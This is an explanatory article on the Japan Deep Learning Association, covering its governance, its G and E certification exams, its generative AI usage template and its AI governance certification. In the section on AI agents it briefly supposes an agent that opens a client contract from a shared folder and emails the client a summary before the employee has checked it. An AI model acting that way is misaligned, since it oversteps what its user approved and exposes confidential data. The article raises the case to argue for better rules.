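# The Japan Deep Learning Association and its chair, Yutaka Matsuo

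## What is the Japan Deep Learning Association, and who runs it?

The Japan Deep Learning Association (JDLA) is a non-profit industry body in Tokyo that a group of AI start-ups founded on 1 June 2017. Its stated purpose is to promote deep learning as a driving force for the competitiveness of Japanese industry. It is a general incorporated association (一般社団法人), an ordinary private legal form that carries no public authority. Yutaka Matsuo, a professor of engineering at the University of Tokyo, has chaired it since 2017, and its members are companies, individual experts and local governments. Its two main exams are the G exam for people in business and the E exam for engineers, and it also holds a short online test on generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or code on request). It publishes a free template of workplace rules for generative AI, and in 2026 it began certifying companies'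 AI governance, meaning the rules, roles and checks by which they manage the risks of the AI they use.

Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers, which learn patterns from large amounts of data. Around 2012 it made computers much better at recognising images and sound. In *ディープラーニングの今*, a slide talk published by Japan's Ministry of Finance, Matsuo distinguishes it from two older kinds of software also called AI: ordinary programs, which have automated repetitive work since the 1980s, and programs that analyse large amounts of data, which spread from the 2000s. By his account, a payroll system and a sales dashboard can both be called AI even if neither uses deep learning. This loose use of the term was one of the founders' main complaints.

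Matsuo earned his bachelor's degree (1997), master's (1999) and doctorate in engineering (2002) at the University of Tokyo. He then worked at the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, a state research institute, and spent time at Stanford as a visiting researcher. He returned to the University of Tokyo as an associate professor in 2007. Matsuo's *ディープラーニングの進展と人づくり* lists his post from 2014 as a project associate professorship in an endowed programme on consumer data. According to the University of Tokyo's *Yutaka Matsuo*, he became a full professor in 2019, after the association had started. His fields are AI, deep learning and web mining, the extraction of patterns from data on the web. The Tokyo Forum's *松尾 豊* (2019) records that he edited the journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence from 2012 to 2014 and then chaired its committee on ethical,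 legal and social issues until 2018. He also advises the government on AI and sits on the boards of large companies.

### Why start-ups founded it

For about a year before June 2017, start-ups whose main business was deep learning met and argued over what they should do. They announced the association that November and held the first G exam in December. Members worked unpaid at first and met at dawn or late at night.

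Their reasons appear in JDLA's *AIがもたらす社会と人材育成について* (2018), a set of slides for a "Pitch to the Minister" meeting. JDLA described deep learning as a technology that comes once in several decades, and said that Japan had lost on the internet and did not want to lose again. It also argued that "AI" had become a suitcase word that could mean anything, and that without some way to recognize good work, bad work would drive it out. A buyer who cannot tell a deep learning system from an old program with a new label will not pay extra for the deep learning system, so the firms that can build one lose out to firms that can only advertise it.

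From this the founders concluded that they had to certify people who had the skills. They expected training to lead to industrial use, and industrial use to make the country more competitive. Matsuo makes a similar argument in his message as chair. He writes that AI has no agreed definition, so "anything and everything can be called artificial intelligence", and expectations can run too high. He calls tests the association's "first and most important activity". He also argues that Japan in particular should hurry, because machines that can "see" suit a manufacturing country and could replace some of the labour lost as the population shrinks.

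The diagnosis is plausible, but the people who distinguished real AI from the rest were selling what they counted as real. Certifying staff is also an indirect remedy for a complaint about products. A company that employs certified staff may well buy more wisely, but an exam pass doesn't guarantee the quality of the system a vendor delivers. The whole account comes from the association itself, in a pitch to a politician and a greeting from its chairman, so it is better evidence of what the founders wanted to be seen doing than of how the year of arguments went.

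### Who appoints whom

JDLA counts the chair, the directors, an auditor and the special advisors as its board. Under Japan's law on general incorporated associations, members elect the directors and the auditor at a general meeting, and if an association has a board, the board chooses a representative from among the directors. JDLA holds a general meeting, and the board times its annual work plan to match. JDLA's public outline does not list terms of office or which classes of member can vote.

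The auditor is Taiji Edogawa, an accountant who runs his own practice. The four special advisors are Hiroshi Komiyama, a former president of the University of Tokyo; Isao Taniguchi, president of the National Institute of Technology; Akio Mimura, honorary chairman of Nippon Steel; and Nobuchika Mori, a guest professor of finance at the University of Tokyo.

The committees below the board have changed a good deal since 2018, when there were three. Matsuo chaired the examination committee, which had separate sections for the G exam, the E exam and the accreditation of courses. The business-use committee, led by the head of the AI company connectome.design, had the widest brief. It contributed proposals while the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry drew up its guidelines on contracts for AI and data, and then worked on a simple contract template for young start-ups. It also studied how to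 standardise the development of machine learning systems. Arisa Ema, a University of Tokyo researcher on AI and society, led the public policy committee. JDLA says this committee discussed social and ethical questions and developments abroad, and held seminars for members on topics such as the revision of Japan's copyright law and the profiling rules in the European Union's data protection regulation.

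JDLA now lists two committees. The Human Resource Development Committee plans and runs the exams and prepares and edits the questions, so it continues the old examination committee under a broader name. The Committee on Law and Technology brings together people who know AI law, the technology and the business. It publishes its discussions and aims to "create precedents" for the use of AI. This is a more active role than holding seminars, because a published, reasoned view gives companies guidance where the law is unclear and no court or ministry has taken a position. JDLA lists no separate committee for business use or public policy, although its *Association activities* includes supplying information to the administrative and legislative branches of government.

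JDLA began study groups in 2020, and they took over some of the older committees' subjects. Under the rules for 2022–23 (JDLA, 2023), the board decides each group's theme and names its chair, who is in principle one of the directors. The chair appoints a few vice chairs from people nominated by member companies. Any member company may apply to send ordinary participants, subject to approval by the chair or a preparatory group, and the chair may invite ministries and agencies to observe. The groups meet eight to ten times a year.

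The board makes the final decision on a study group's work as well as the first. According to JDLA's *研究会のご案内*, a preparatory group narrows the topic, picks the speakers and drafts the report, and the study group debates the draft. The chair then submits both the interim and the final report to the board, and the secretariat publishes the final report only after the board approves it. A study group report is therefore closer to an official position of the association than to a panel's independent finding.

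Three groups appear in JDLA's *What is a Study Group?*, each under a director:

- Ema's group on AI governance started in August 2020 and asked who should manage and evaluate AI systems. It produced two reports and a database, and was in its third round by 2023.
- Mitsunori Nanno, then chief executive of the health technology company FiNC Technologies, led a group on quality assurance in AI contracts. It finished in July 2021 with a handbook for buyers and vendors.
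- Yousuke Okada, chief executive of the AI company ABEJA, led a group on AI data and personal information from June 2021. Its first output was a guide to handling images of faces.

The last case shows both the benefit and the weakness of the arrangement. Someone who runs an AI company knows where data protection rules get in the way, but also has a stake in how leniently people interpret them.

### The board today

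JDLA's current outline names thirteen directors besides Matsuo. The undated page lists one of them, Naoaki Okazaki, at the Institute of Science Tokyo, which opened under that name in October 2024, so the list is later than that. Matsuo was still chair in September 2026, when he presented the new governance certificate in a sponsored Nikkei Business interview, *AIガバナンス第三者認証制度「C認証」がスタート*.

Five directors hold posts at companies. Takeshi Izaki is a senior director at NVIDIA, the American maker of the chips that run most AI, and Tadao Nagasaki is president of OpenAI Japan, part of the company that makes ChatGPT. The others are Yousuke Okada of ABEJA, Satoshi Yagi of the software company FUJISOFT and Takashi Takekawa, founder of the AI training company zero to one. A sixth director, Nanno, also comes from business but has since left the top post at FiNC Technologies.

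The board has just as many academics, six including Matsuo. Matsuo, Ema and Keita Nishiyama are at the University of Tokyo, Hironobu Fujiyoshi and Takayoshi Yamashita are professors at Chubu University, and the sixth is Okazaki. Matsuo, Ema, Fujiyoshi and Yamashita were already among the association's twelve expert members in 2018. The board also has a lawyer, Taichi Kakinuma of Storia Law Office.

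The executive director, Ryutaro Okada, has made his career in business. Born in 1974, he started his first company while a student at Keio University, sold it, founded several more and co-founded ABEJA in 2012. He later ran the secretariat of Infinity Ventures Summit, a gathering of technology executives. In 2017 he helped set up JDLA and became its secretary-general, and he joined the board the following year. Seven of the fourteen board members, including Okada, come from companies, and two of those seven have led or co-founded ABEJA.

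JDLA does not publish joining dates with the list. Geodesic Capital's *Tadao Nagasaki* dates his start at OpenAI Japan to April 2024, after more than twelve years at Amazon Web Services in Japan, so he cannot have represented OpenAI on the board before then. The only clue for Izaki is that Ryutaro Okada gave a talk in July 2024 using slides Izaki had made at NVIDIA in December 2023, which suggests some contact by then but does not establish a board seat.

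It is a little odd that two American suppliers now help to direct an association that start-ups created so that Japan would not lose another technology to foreign competitors. Their involvement makes sense if the aim is for Japanese industry to use AI well, since they supply the models and the chips. But it suggests that the emphasis has shifted from building the technology toward using it. All five companies sell AI or related services, and none is a manufacturer of the kind that Matsuo's message describes as the main beneficiary. The closest link to such a manufacturer is Mimura of Nippon Steel, who is an advisor.

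### Members and money

JDLA has four classes of member. Regular members are companies with deep learning as a core business. Supporting members are companies that agree with the association's activities, and are divided into platinum, gold and silver tiers. Expert members join as individuals, and municipal members are prefectures, cities and boards of education. Only regular members and platinum and gold supporting members may nominate vice chairs for the study groups.

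The first column of figures below comes from JDLA's December 2018 slides, and the second comes from the executive director's July 2024 talk, *AI時代に求められる人材育成* (Okada, 2024).

| Class | December 2018 | July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular members (companies) | 19 | 46 |
| Supporting members (companies) | 15 | 49 |
| Expert members (individuals) | 12 | not in the talk |
| Public bodies | none listed | 25 |

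Supporting members more than tripled in that time and overtook the regular ones, so the association is less dominated by specialists than it was. Nine of the regular members had gone public since joining. The public bodies are seven prefectures, sixteen cities and wards, and the education boards of Hiroshima and Yamaguchi, with no national ministries. JDLA's *Association Member* gives no totals for companies but names twenty experts, including lawyers, a Google DeepMind researcher and Hiroaki Kitano, the head of Sony Computer Science Laboratories. Parts of that page are old (it still gives Matsuo the title he held before 2019), so twenty is only a rough guide to the present number.

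JDLA's outline and member page include neither accounts nor a scale of dues, but its exam fees allow a rough estimate of income. Okada's running totals imply that 23,359 people sat the G exam in 2023 and 2,177 sat the E exam. In July 2024 the G exam cost ¥13,200, or ¥5,500 for students, and the E exam cost ¥33,000, or ¥22,000 for students. At those prices, the 2023 candidates would have paid about ¥176 million if all had been students and about ¥380 million if none had, including tax and before any discounts. The total was probably nearer the upper figure, since the G exam is aimed at people in business. These figures are revenue, not profit, and the cost of running the exams is unknown. The revenue is still substantial for an association that began with volunteers meeting before work, and it depends on demand for JDLA's certificates. JDLA also receives dues from nearly a hundred companies.

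## What do the G and E exams test, and what does a pass show?

Anyone may take the G (generalist) exam, but JDLA requires E exam candidates to have completed an accredited programme, which is a university or company course that meets JDLA's standards. Engineers do not need to take the G exam before the E exam.

The table gives the terms for 2026. The G exam terms come from TAC's *【更新版 G検定の試験概要】『スッキリわかるディープラーニング G検定(ジェネラリスト) テキスト&問題演習 第３版』をお持ちの方へ* (2026), a notice to buyers of an exam textbook. The E exam terms come from oaoage's *E資格 2027年2月の試験日と申込み期間（12/1〜）・合格率*, a page that collects JDLA's announcements.

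| | G exam | E exam |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Knowing what AI can do and where a business can use it | Understanding deep learning and implementing it |
| Eligibility | Open to all | Accredited programme completed in the past two years |
| Questions | About 145, multiple choice | About 100, multiple choice |
| Time | 100 minutes online, 120 at a test centre | 120 minutes |
| Place | Home or test centre | Test centre |
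| Fee with tax | ¥13,200 (students ¥5,500) | ¥33,000 (students ¥22,000, JDLA members ¥27,500) |
| Sittings a year | Six online, three at test centres | Two |

JDLA has not raised either exam's fee since 2018, apart from consumption tax, but it has shortened the G exam. In 2018 candidates had two hours for about 220 questions, or 33 seconds each. Since January 2026 they have had 41 seconds per question online and 50 at a test centre, which still favours people who recognise a term at once over people who reason their way to an answer. E exam candidates get 72 seconds per question, as they did in 2018.

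### Syllabus and sample questions

JDLA's *Deep Learning for GENERAL* sets out the G syllabus for an English-language sitting in January 2021. The syllabus starts with what AI is and with old debates in the field, such as whether a machine can connect symbols to the things they stand for. It then covers machine learning, neural networks and their use in images, language, speech and robots, and ends with industrial applications, law and ethics. JDLA has since revised the syllabus, and the current version dates from the sixth round of 2024.

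The E syllabus is narrower and more mathematical. *E資格とは*, from the training company アガルート, lists four areas: applied mathematics (probability, statistics and information theory), machine learning, deep learning, and the tools for developing and running systems. The list already included generative models and newer topics such as neural networks for graphs and methods for explaining a model's output. JDLA introduced a new syllabus with the second exam of 2026.

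A few questions that JDLA showed the government in 2018 give a better idea of the level. In one G question, candidates must find the false statement about the EU's General Data Protection Regulation:

- The rules do not bind a Japanese company that has no base in the EU.
- A company that breaks the rules may have to pay a large fine.
- The regulation contains new rights over personal data, including rights concerning profiling and data portability (taking one's data to another service).

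The first statement is false. The regulation also covers companies outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. Knowing this doesn't qualify someone to draft a privacy policy, but they would know to call a lawyer before launching an app in France, which is about what an employer needs from a generalist. Another G question is closer to a vocabulary test. Candidates have to know that Faster R-CNN, YOLO and SSD are methods that both locate and classify objects in an image.

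The E questions go into the mechanics. JDLA's example on stochastic gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, consists of a short program with one line missing. Training means adjusting a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its error is small. The gradient is the slope of the error: if it is positive, raising the weight raises the error. The method estimates the gradient from a small random sample of the data and then moves each weight a little in the opposite direction. The size of the step depends on a number called the learning rate. For a weight *w*, a gradient *g* and a learning rate *η*, the rule is

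new *w* = *w* − *η* × *g*

Candidates choose from four lines of code that differ only in what they do with the step *η* × *g*. Suppose that a network has a single weight and that its error is (*w* − 3)², so that the best value is 3. If the weight is now 4, the error is 1 and the gradient is 2 × (4 − 3) = 2. With a learning rate of 0.1 the step is 0.2, and the four options give these results:

| Option | What the line does | New weight | New error |
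|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Subtracts the step from the weight | 3.8 | 0.64 |
| (b) | Adds the step to the weight | 4.2 | 1.44 |
| (c) | Replaces the weight with the step | 0.2 | 7.84 |
| (d) | Multiplies the weight by the step | 0.8 | 4.84 |

Option (a) is correct, and it is the only one that brings the error down here. (JDLA left an index off the gradients in all four options, so none of the lines would run exactly as printed, but the intended answer is clear.)

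The other E example is about GoogLeNet, an image recognition network that Google researchers published in 2014. During training, side branches partway through the network also classify the image, and their errors count toward the total. To spot the false claim, that these branches reduce computation, candidates need to know more than the network's name. The branches add computation, and their purpose is to help the early layers learn.

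Both E questions require understanding, but neither requires the candidate to write a program. Choosing the right line from four options is easier than writing it, and much easier than working out why a model that ran without errors learned nothing useful.

### Candidates and pass rates

JDLA's running totals reached 121,123 sittings and 80,087 passes for the G exam by July 2024, and 10,915 sittings and 7,885 passes for the E exam. The yearly figures below are the differences between successive running totals. The 2026 figures come from the official results in oaoage's *G検定 2027年1月の試験日と申込み期間（1/8まで）・合格率* and the same site's page on the E exam. All figures count sittings, so a person who failed and tried again is counted twice.

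| Year | G sat | G passed | G pass rate | E sat | E passed | E pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,448 | 823 | 57% | – | – | – |
| 2018 | 4,668 | 2,876 | 62% | 337 | 234 | 69% |
| 2019 | 15,159 | 10,824 | 71% | 1,083 | 717 | 66% |
| 2020 | 26,100 | 17,172 | 66% | 1,042 | 709 | 68% |
| 2021 | 20,911 | 13,217 | 63% | 2,858 | 2,196 | 77% |
| 2022 | 20,660 | 13,079 | 63% | 2,224 | 1,626 | 73% |
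| 2023 | 23,359 | 15,938 | 68% | 2,177 | 1,536 | 71% |
| 2024, to July | 8,818 | 6,158 | 70% | 1,194 | 867 | 73% |
| 2026, G to September, E February only | 53,010 | 41,978 | 79% | 1,317 | 911 | 69% |

At the end of 2018, JDLA was aiming for 100,000 people. G exam passes up to July 2024 and in 2026 total 122,065, not counting the rounds in between, so JDLA has almost certainly reached that goal.

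Nearly all the growth is in the G exam. Its first five rounds of 2026 drew more than twice as many candidates as all of 2023, while the February 2026 E exam was only slightly larger than the rounds of early 2024. Companies evidently want many more people who can talk about AI than people who can build it, or at least find them easier to train.

JDLA intended the G exam for business people, but in the early years many candidates had technical jobs. In the November 2018 round, by JDLA's count, 1,385 of the 2,680 candidates worked in information systems or in research and development. The pass rate was 75% for research and development staff, 62% for sales staff and 51% for production staff. A pass therefore partly reflects what a candidate knew before studying for the exam.

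The jump in 2020 came from a single round, the July exam, for which JDLA halved the fee from ¥12,000 to ¥6,000 before tax, and from ¥5,000 to ¥2,500 for students. Matsuo explained, in JDLA notices excerpted on the social bookmarking site Hatena Bookmark, that people stuck at home in the pandemic could study during the hours they no longer spent commuting. Several course providers also made some of their online lessons free. The number of candidates nearly doubled, from 6,298 in the previous round to 12,552, and 8,656 passed.

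JDLA linked the increase to the pandemic, but the price probably mattered a great deal. The discount applied only to that round, and there were only 7,250 more candidates in the rest of the year, although the pandemic had not ended. Some of the July candidates might otherwise have taken the exam later. The offer also cost JDLA very little, because twice as many candidates at half the fee would have brought in almost the same income from the round as before, if the share of students did not change.

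JDLA had less success with its short, twice-yearly Generative AI Test, which covered using generative AI safely and effectively at work. In December 2024, 1,911 people took it and 1,339 passed. JDLA has since discontinued it, even though demand for this kind of test was growing. According to クラウド Watch's *GUGAの「生成AIパスポート試験」、2026年6月試験で累計受験者数が11万名を突破* (2026), another association's rival exam, the Generative AI Passport, drew 21,752 people in June 2026, about twice as many as a year earlier. That is more than any 2026 round of the G exam up to September.

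### What a G pass shows

Most candidates take the G exam at home, with no invigilator in the room. Guides for candidates explain how to prepare a cheat sheet. When JDLA chose this format in 2017, candidates needed some skill to look up an answer in half a minute, but a chatbot can now answer most questions of this kind in seconds.

The test-centre sittings, which JDLA introduced as a special event in 2025 and made regular in 2026, allow a rough check. oaoage lists separate pass rates for three rounds:

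| Round in 2026 | Passed online | Passed at a test centre |
|---|---|---|
| March | 78.8% | 64.8% |
| May | 85.0% | 70.3% |
| September | 79.9% | 62.6% |

In every round, the pass rate was 14 to 17 percentage points lower at test centres than at home, even though test-centre candidates had twenty minutes more. Some people at home may look up answers, but the gap doesn't prove it, because candidates chose where to sit the exam and those who chose a test centre may have been less well prepared. Judging by the pass rates, they made up only 13% to 18% of each round. Still, the extra time should have narrowed the gap, and an employer who wants to know what someone can remember unaided has good reason to give more weight to a test-centre pass.

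The G exam's pass rate rose from 63% in 2022 to 79% in 2026, but it is hard to tell what the rise means. Chatbots, better textbooks and a less rushed exam could each account for part of it. JDLA publishes neither the pass mark nor candidates' scores, so nobody outside can check whether the standard has stayed the same. About half of the working adults who take the IT Passport, the state's entry-level computing exam, pass it. IPA's *ITパスポート試験 試験結果* (2026) gives pass rates for April to July 2026 of 52% for those in the IT industry and 53% for those outside it. The G exam is not very selective, though this comparison doesn't show that it is easier than the IT Passport, because different people take the two exams.

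Study time is probably more informative than the pass rate. In a JDLA survey of 2026 candidates with 881 usable answers, 32% had studied for 30 to 50 hours, 22% for 15 to 30 hours and 20% for 50 to 70 hours. A typical candidate has spent a few weeks of evenings on the subject, which should be enough to follow a meeting with an AI vendor and ask sensible questions, but it isn't enough to judge whether the vendor's model works. One candidate, a high school student whose comments JDLA chose for its English page, similarly called the exam "a fairly good introductory exam" that can't attest to the skills of a real AI engineer.

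### What an E pass shows

In its 2018 slides, JDLA itself wrote that a short exam alone can hardly measure an engineer's ability, because deep learning takes time to learn and involves an element of chance. Two engineers can train the same network on the same data and get somewhat different results. Much of the work is finding out why, which a two-hour multiple-choice exam doesn't test.

JDLA addresses this by requiring an accredited programme. Providers must follow JDLA's syllabus and standards and include many programming exercises in Python, the language most people use for machine learning. Providers choose the price, length, teaching method and exercise topics. There were seven such programmes at the end of 2018. JDLA also required the programmes because Japan needed more people able to teach the subject.

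To book the exam, a candidate enters the course provider's name, the completion number it issued and the completion date, which must fall within the two years before the exam. Each provider sets its own conditions for completing the course, according to oaoage.

This makes the E exam a better credential than the G exam, but it also leaves the most important judgement, whether someone can program a working network, to the provider instead of JDLA. The provider's customer is the person it is judging or that person's employer, so a lenient provider might attract more students than a strict one. The common exam limits this problem, since a provider whose students keep failing would look bad, but it relies on the same multiple-choice questions that JDLA considers insufficient. JDLA is not disinterested either, as its board includes the founder of a company that sells AI training.

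The date of a pass also matters to employers. JDLA attaches the year of the exam to each qualification because the technology changes quickly. A 2018 pass is evidence that someone understood networks like GoogLeNet, but not that they can work with the large language models behind today's chatbots.

### Pay, jobs and the community

JDLA promotes its exams with stories of people who received a pay rise or changed careers after passing. One on its English page is from a job-seeker with no experience who used what they had learned for the G exam when interviewing and got an offer as an AI engineer. JDLA selected this story. It may well be true, but someone who studies AI in the evenings to change jobs might have found a new job without the certificate.

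The 2018 survey of people who had passed the G exam has a similar problem. JDLA put the questions on the sign-up form for a gathering of successful candidates, so it heard only from people who had passed and were pleased enough to want to meet the others. They said they had organised their knowledge, could now talk with engineers and vendors, and had gained some recognition from colleagues. A few from the first round had started projects. These benefits are believable and modest, but the replies contain nothing about people who failed, or who passed and noticed no difference.

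Course sellers go further. LEC's *G検定講座*, a prospectus for a ¥36,500 course on a university campus, tells students that passing before they graduate will help them in job hunting, but LEC offers no evidence for this. Testing such a claim would require comparing people who passed with similar people who did not, and neither JDLA's stories nor its survey does that.

According to the economy ministry's *Society5.0時代のデジタル人材育成に関する検討会報告書を踏まえた検討状況について* (経済産業省, 2026), employers in Japan do not necessarily value people who have acquired new skills, and workers can't easily predict how their own company will reward them, which weakens their motivation to learn. The ministry was writing about digital skills as a whole, not JDLA's exams, but its finding is a reason to doubt that a certificate alone leads to higher pay.

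There is better evidence that employers take the exams seriously. Several large companies, including Panasonic and Hitachi subsidiaries, entered groups of staff for the January 2021 sitting, and the mobile operator NTT Docomo subsidised its employees' fees. NRI System Techno, an IT company, had sent engineers to the E exam since 2018 and began recommending the G exam in 2019. It expected young engineers to take up the offer and was surprised by how many executives and managers did. That these companies spent money on the exams is stronger evidence than praise, but it shows only that they considered the training worthwhile. They may have cared more about a shared vocabulary than about what any individual's pass proved.

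People who pass either exam can also join the Community of Deep Learning Evangelists (CDLE), which runs study sessions and hackathons. For someone with no colleagues interested in AI, this may be worth more than the certificate. JDLA said in 2018 that many people who had passed were struggling alone and wanted companions. The 33,355 members it reported at the end of 2020 exactly match the total number of G and E passes up to then, so the figure includes people who never attended anything and counts twice anyone who passed both exams.

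## What do JDLA's generative AI guidelines and governance certification ask of organisations?

Few employers had rules on how staff could use generative AI when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. JDLA held an emergency event on generative AI in March 2023, and on 1 May it published its usage guidelines, a free template that organisations can use to write their own rules. In 2026 it added the AI Governance Core Certification, or C certification, a third-party check of a company's basic AI governance.

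### The template and its versions

Anyone can download the template from JDLA's website. In notices excerpted on Hatena Bookmark, JDLA asks organisations to add to it or change it to suit their purposes, but its July 2024 slides describe the template as ready to use as is. Adapting it is safer, because the right rule often depends on which AI service an organisation has bought. The template has no legal force and binds staff only once their employer adopts it. It is separate from the government's AI guidelines for business.

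Matsuo wrote the introduction, but it is unclear who drafted the clauses. JDLA revised the template as version 1.1 in October 2023 and warned that the video of its May press conference no longer matched the current text. It is unclear what changed. In June 2023, between the two versions, Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission warned businesses about entering personal data into generative AI. The clause on personal data may well have needed revising as a result, but this is only an inference from the dates.

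Version 1.1 still seems to be current. yostos's *参考ガイドライン一覧*, a personal reference list with entries up to December 2025, gives it as JDLA's guideline and lists no separate edition for images, though a personal list could easily have missed one.

### What staff may enter

The template covers what staff enter into an AI service and how they use the output. Kashima City's *生成AIの利用ガイドライン* (2023), adopted in Ibaraki Prefecture two months after version 1.1, covers the same subjects and gives legal reasons for its rules. It does not credit JDLA, so it shows how one organisation handled these questions at the time, not JDLA's exact wording.

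| What an employee might enter | Kashima's rule | Main legal reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else's copyrighted text or image | Allowed | The Copyright Act permits data analysis |
| A registered logo or design, or a celebrity's name or photo | Allowed | Entering it is not commercial use |
| Personal data | Banned | The Act on the Protection of Personal Information restricts passing it to others |
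| Another company's secrets, received under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) | Banned | Entering them may break the contract |
| The organisation's own secrets | Banned | They may lose legal protection |

The first row may surprise readers from other countries. Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act lets people use a work without permission when their purpose is not to enjoy what it expresses, as in data analysis. The use must not go beyond what is necessary or unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Kashima illustrates the limit with a server where staff store other people's writing for an AI to use. This is probably lawful if only the AI uses the collection, but not if staff can also open and read the texts, because the server then replaces copies they would otherwise have to buy.

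A business generally needs a person's consent to give their personal data to a third party, and the conditions are stricter if the recipient is abroad. Whether typing a name into a chatbot counts as giving it to a third party depends on what the provider does with it. The commission's 2023 warning concerned providers that use the data for more than producing the answer, such as training their models. Kashima calls the question very complicated and bans personal data even when training is switched off, because the provider still keeps the input on its servers for a time. Kobe City University of Foreign Studies (2025) also bans personal data and tells staff and students to switch off training in every service they use.

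Under the clause on NDAs, the AI provider is a third party, so entering a client's secret discloses it. Kashima concedes that there is probably no breach if the employee uses the information for the purpose the client agreed to and the provider either stores nothing or looks at inputs only to detect abuse. The city still bans entering such secrets, since a provider could change its settings in an update.

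An organisation that enters its own secrets into a generative AI service breaks no law, but it risks losing trade secret protection or the ability to patent an invention if the provider may reuse what customers type. The Unfair Competition Prevention Act protects a trade secret only while its holder manages it as a secret, and an inventor cannot normally patent something already public.

### How staff may use the output

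Kashima first addresses errors. A language model writes plausible text by predicting likely next words, and some of it may be false, so staff must check it against other evidence. They also must not publish a document made up entirely of unedited AI text.

The next risk is infringement. Under Japanese law, a new work infringes copyright if it resembles an earlier work and derives from it. Kashima notes that there is no clear standard for AI output, and cautiously bars staff from naming an author or a work in a prompt or using an AI trained only on one author. Staff must also look for similar works before publishing and, for a logo or slogan, search registered trademarks and designs. Selling goods under a lookalike of a famous logo can infringe, even though entering the logo into an AI does not.

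False statements about a real person can amount to defamation, and Kashima adds that using them may violate articles 19 and 20 of the personal information act. Those articles apply to businesses, while the equivalent duties of local governments are in articles 63 and 64. The city probably took the passage from rules written for companies, a small example of the errors that can occur when an organisation uses a template without adapting it.

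Copyright in AI output depends on whether a person made a creative contribution. Kashima expects ordinary chatbot text to have no copyright, so that anyone may copy it, and advises staff to revise it. But for images, it counts generating many versions and picking a favourite as a creative contribution. The Agency for Cultural Affairs took a stricter view in March 2024, saying that neither the number of attempts nor the act of choosing is enough by itself. An organisation still relying on rules from 2023 could therefore believe it owned an image that competitors were free to use.

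Finally, the provider's terms can prohibit uses that are legal. At the time, Midjourney, an image generator, did not let users of its free plan use their images commercially, while OpenAI set no such limit on ChatGPT's output. OpenAI did prohibit tailored legal advice that had not been reviewed by a qualified person.

### A client's contract

Suppose an employee of a parts manufacturer wants a chatbot to list the ways either side can end a draft supply contract that a client sent under an NDA. Under rules like Kashima's, she must first check that her employer has approved the chatbot. Kashima names the permitted services, and staff must discuss any other with the city's digital office before using it.

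Copyright is not an obstacle, even if the contract is original enough to be protected, because she wants an analysis of it. The names and telephone numbers of the client's staff are personal data, so she deletes them. The main problem is that the prices, quantities and delivery terms are still the client's secrets, and some may be her own company's too. Under Kashima's rule, she cannot give the chatbot the draft. She can still ask it how supply contracts usually end and then read the draft herself.

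Another employer could lawfully let staff paste in the same document if it had a business account whose provider neither trains on inputs nor keeps them, and an NDA that allows the client's information to be used for negotiating this contract. The answer depends on the NDA and the provider's terms, and the employee has probably read neither. A rule that tells her to "be careful with confidential information" leaves her with a legal question she cannot answer. The employer's lawyers need to decide in advance which services staff may use with which kinds of contract.

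If she is allowed to go ahead, the rules on output apply. The chatbot might give a notice period of 30 days where the contract has 90, or leave out an exception in an annex, so she has to compare each item with the clause it came from. Nobody owns the copyright in the summary, but that hardly matters for an internal document. A lawyer should review the summary before the company relies on it to cancel a contract. Kashima would also have her keep the original answer and record that an AI produced it.

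### Who uses the template, and does it suit AI agents?

There is no count of organisations that have adopted the template, and adoption is hard to track because the template is free to download. The best evidence is *生成AIガイドラインに新解釈を加える* (2025), by a working group of the Japan Users Association of Information Systems (JUAS), a body for companies that use IT. It reports that many companies use JDLA's guidelines as a reference, and names Chiba Prefecture and Sophia University as organisations that cite them in their own rules. This carries more weight than JDLA's own description because JUAS is independent of JDLA, but "many" is vague.

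The same group thought the guidelines needed rewriting. It revised JDLA's text to make it easier to understand and use, so that people would both use AI more and follow the rules. Its successors went further in *生成AI活用ガイドライン* (2026), which they arranged around some twenty examples from different industries, each with its risks and a recommended course of action. An employee handling a contract can look up "contract" more easily than she can work out which of five legal categories it falls under. The guide cites a government survey in which 46.8% of Japanese companies used generative AI at work, against 84.7% in the United States and 84.4% in China. The survey does not show that cautious rules caused the low figure, and companies may have had other reasons to hold back.

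The law firm Oh-Ebashi observed that companies often start with fairly conservative rules because many legal questions are open, and advised them to keep reviewing the rules as services, court decisions and laws change. The government's Digital Agency (デジタル庁) later wrote a template for ministries, *〇〇省 生成AIシステム利活用ルール（ひな形 Ver1.0）* (2025), which divides its rules into those that apply before use and those that apply during it. Before starting, officials have to know which AI environment they may use, whom to ask for help and what to do if something goes wrong. These requirements are more practical than a list of legal risks, and a company could usefully add them to JDLA's template.

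AI agents, which carry out a task in several steps with tools such as email and file storage, are a more serious problem for rules like these. The rules depend on a person deciding what to enter and then what to do with the answer. If the employee in the example asks an agent to prepare for her meeting with the client, the agent may find the contract in a shared folder and read it without her pasting anything. It may also email the client a summary before she has checked it. The law on personal data and secrets still applies, but she no longer makes the choices that the rules govern. An employer would need additional rules on which folders an agent can open, which actions need a person's approval and who reads the log. Version 1.1 dates from when most people used generative AI by typing into a chat window, so it probably doesn't deal with agents well.

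### What the C certification checks

JDLA had been studying how to audit AI for some time before 2026. According to JDLA's *「AIガバナンスとその評価」研究会（第Ⅲ期）第6回 開催報告* (2023), Hiroshi Kitamura of the electronics company NEC told its governance study group in January 2023 about two international standards then in preparation. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, and ISO/IEC 42006 covers the bodies that audit it. JDLA chose to offer a certification smaller in scope than these standards.

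Matsuo explains the scheme in the sponsored Nikkei Business interview, where the questions are friendly. He says companies often ask JDLA what exactly they should do about AI governance. JDLA's answer has four parts, which are the criteria for certification:

- The company knows which AI it uses.
- It has set up a body responsible for dealing with risk.
- It assesses the risks.
- It responds to them.

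He warns, for example, that AI used by staff without the company's knowledge can end up connected to its internal systems. This fits agents better than the 2023 template does, because it starts from what the AI can access rather than what an employee types. For the parts manufacturer, the first criterion would mean finding out that the sales team has connected an agent to the shared folder, and the fourth might mean restricting the agent to folders without client contracts.

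Before applying for certification, a company must work with a consulting company that JDLA has selected from its members for its knowledge and experience. The consultant checks the company's current situation and helps it write internal rules and put them into practice. The company then applies to JDLA, which carries out the review itself and grants the certificate. Some consultants may continue advising the company afterwards.

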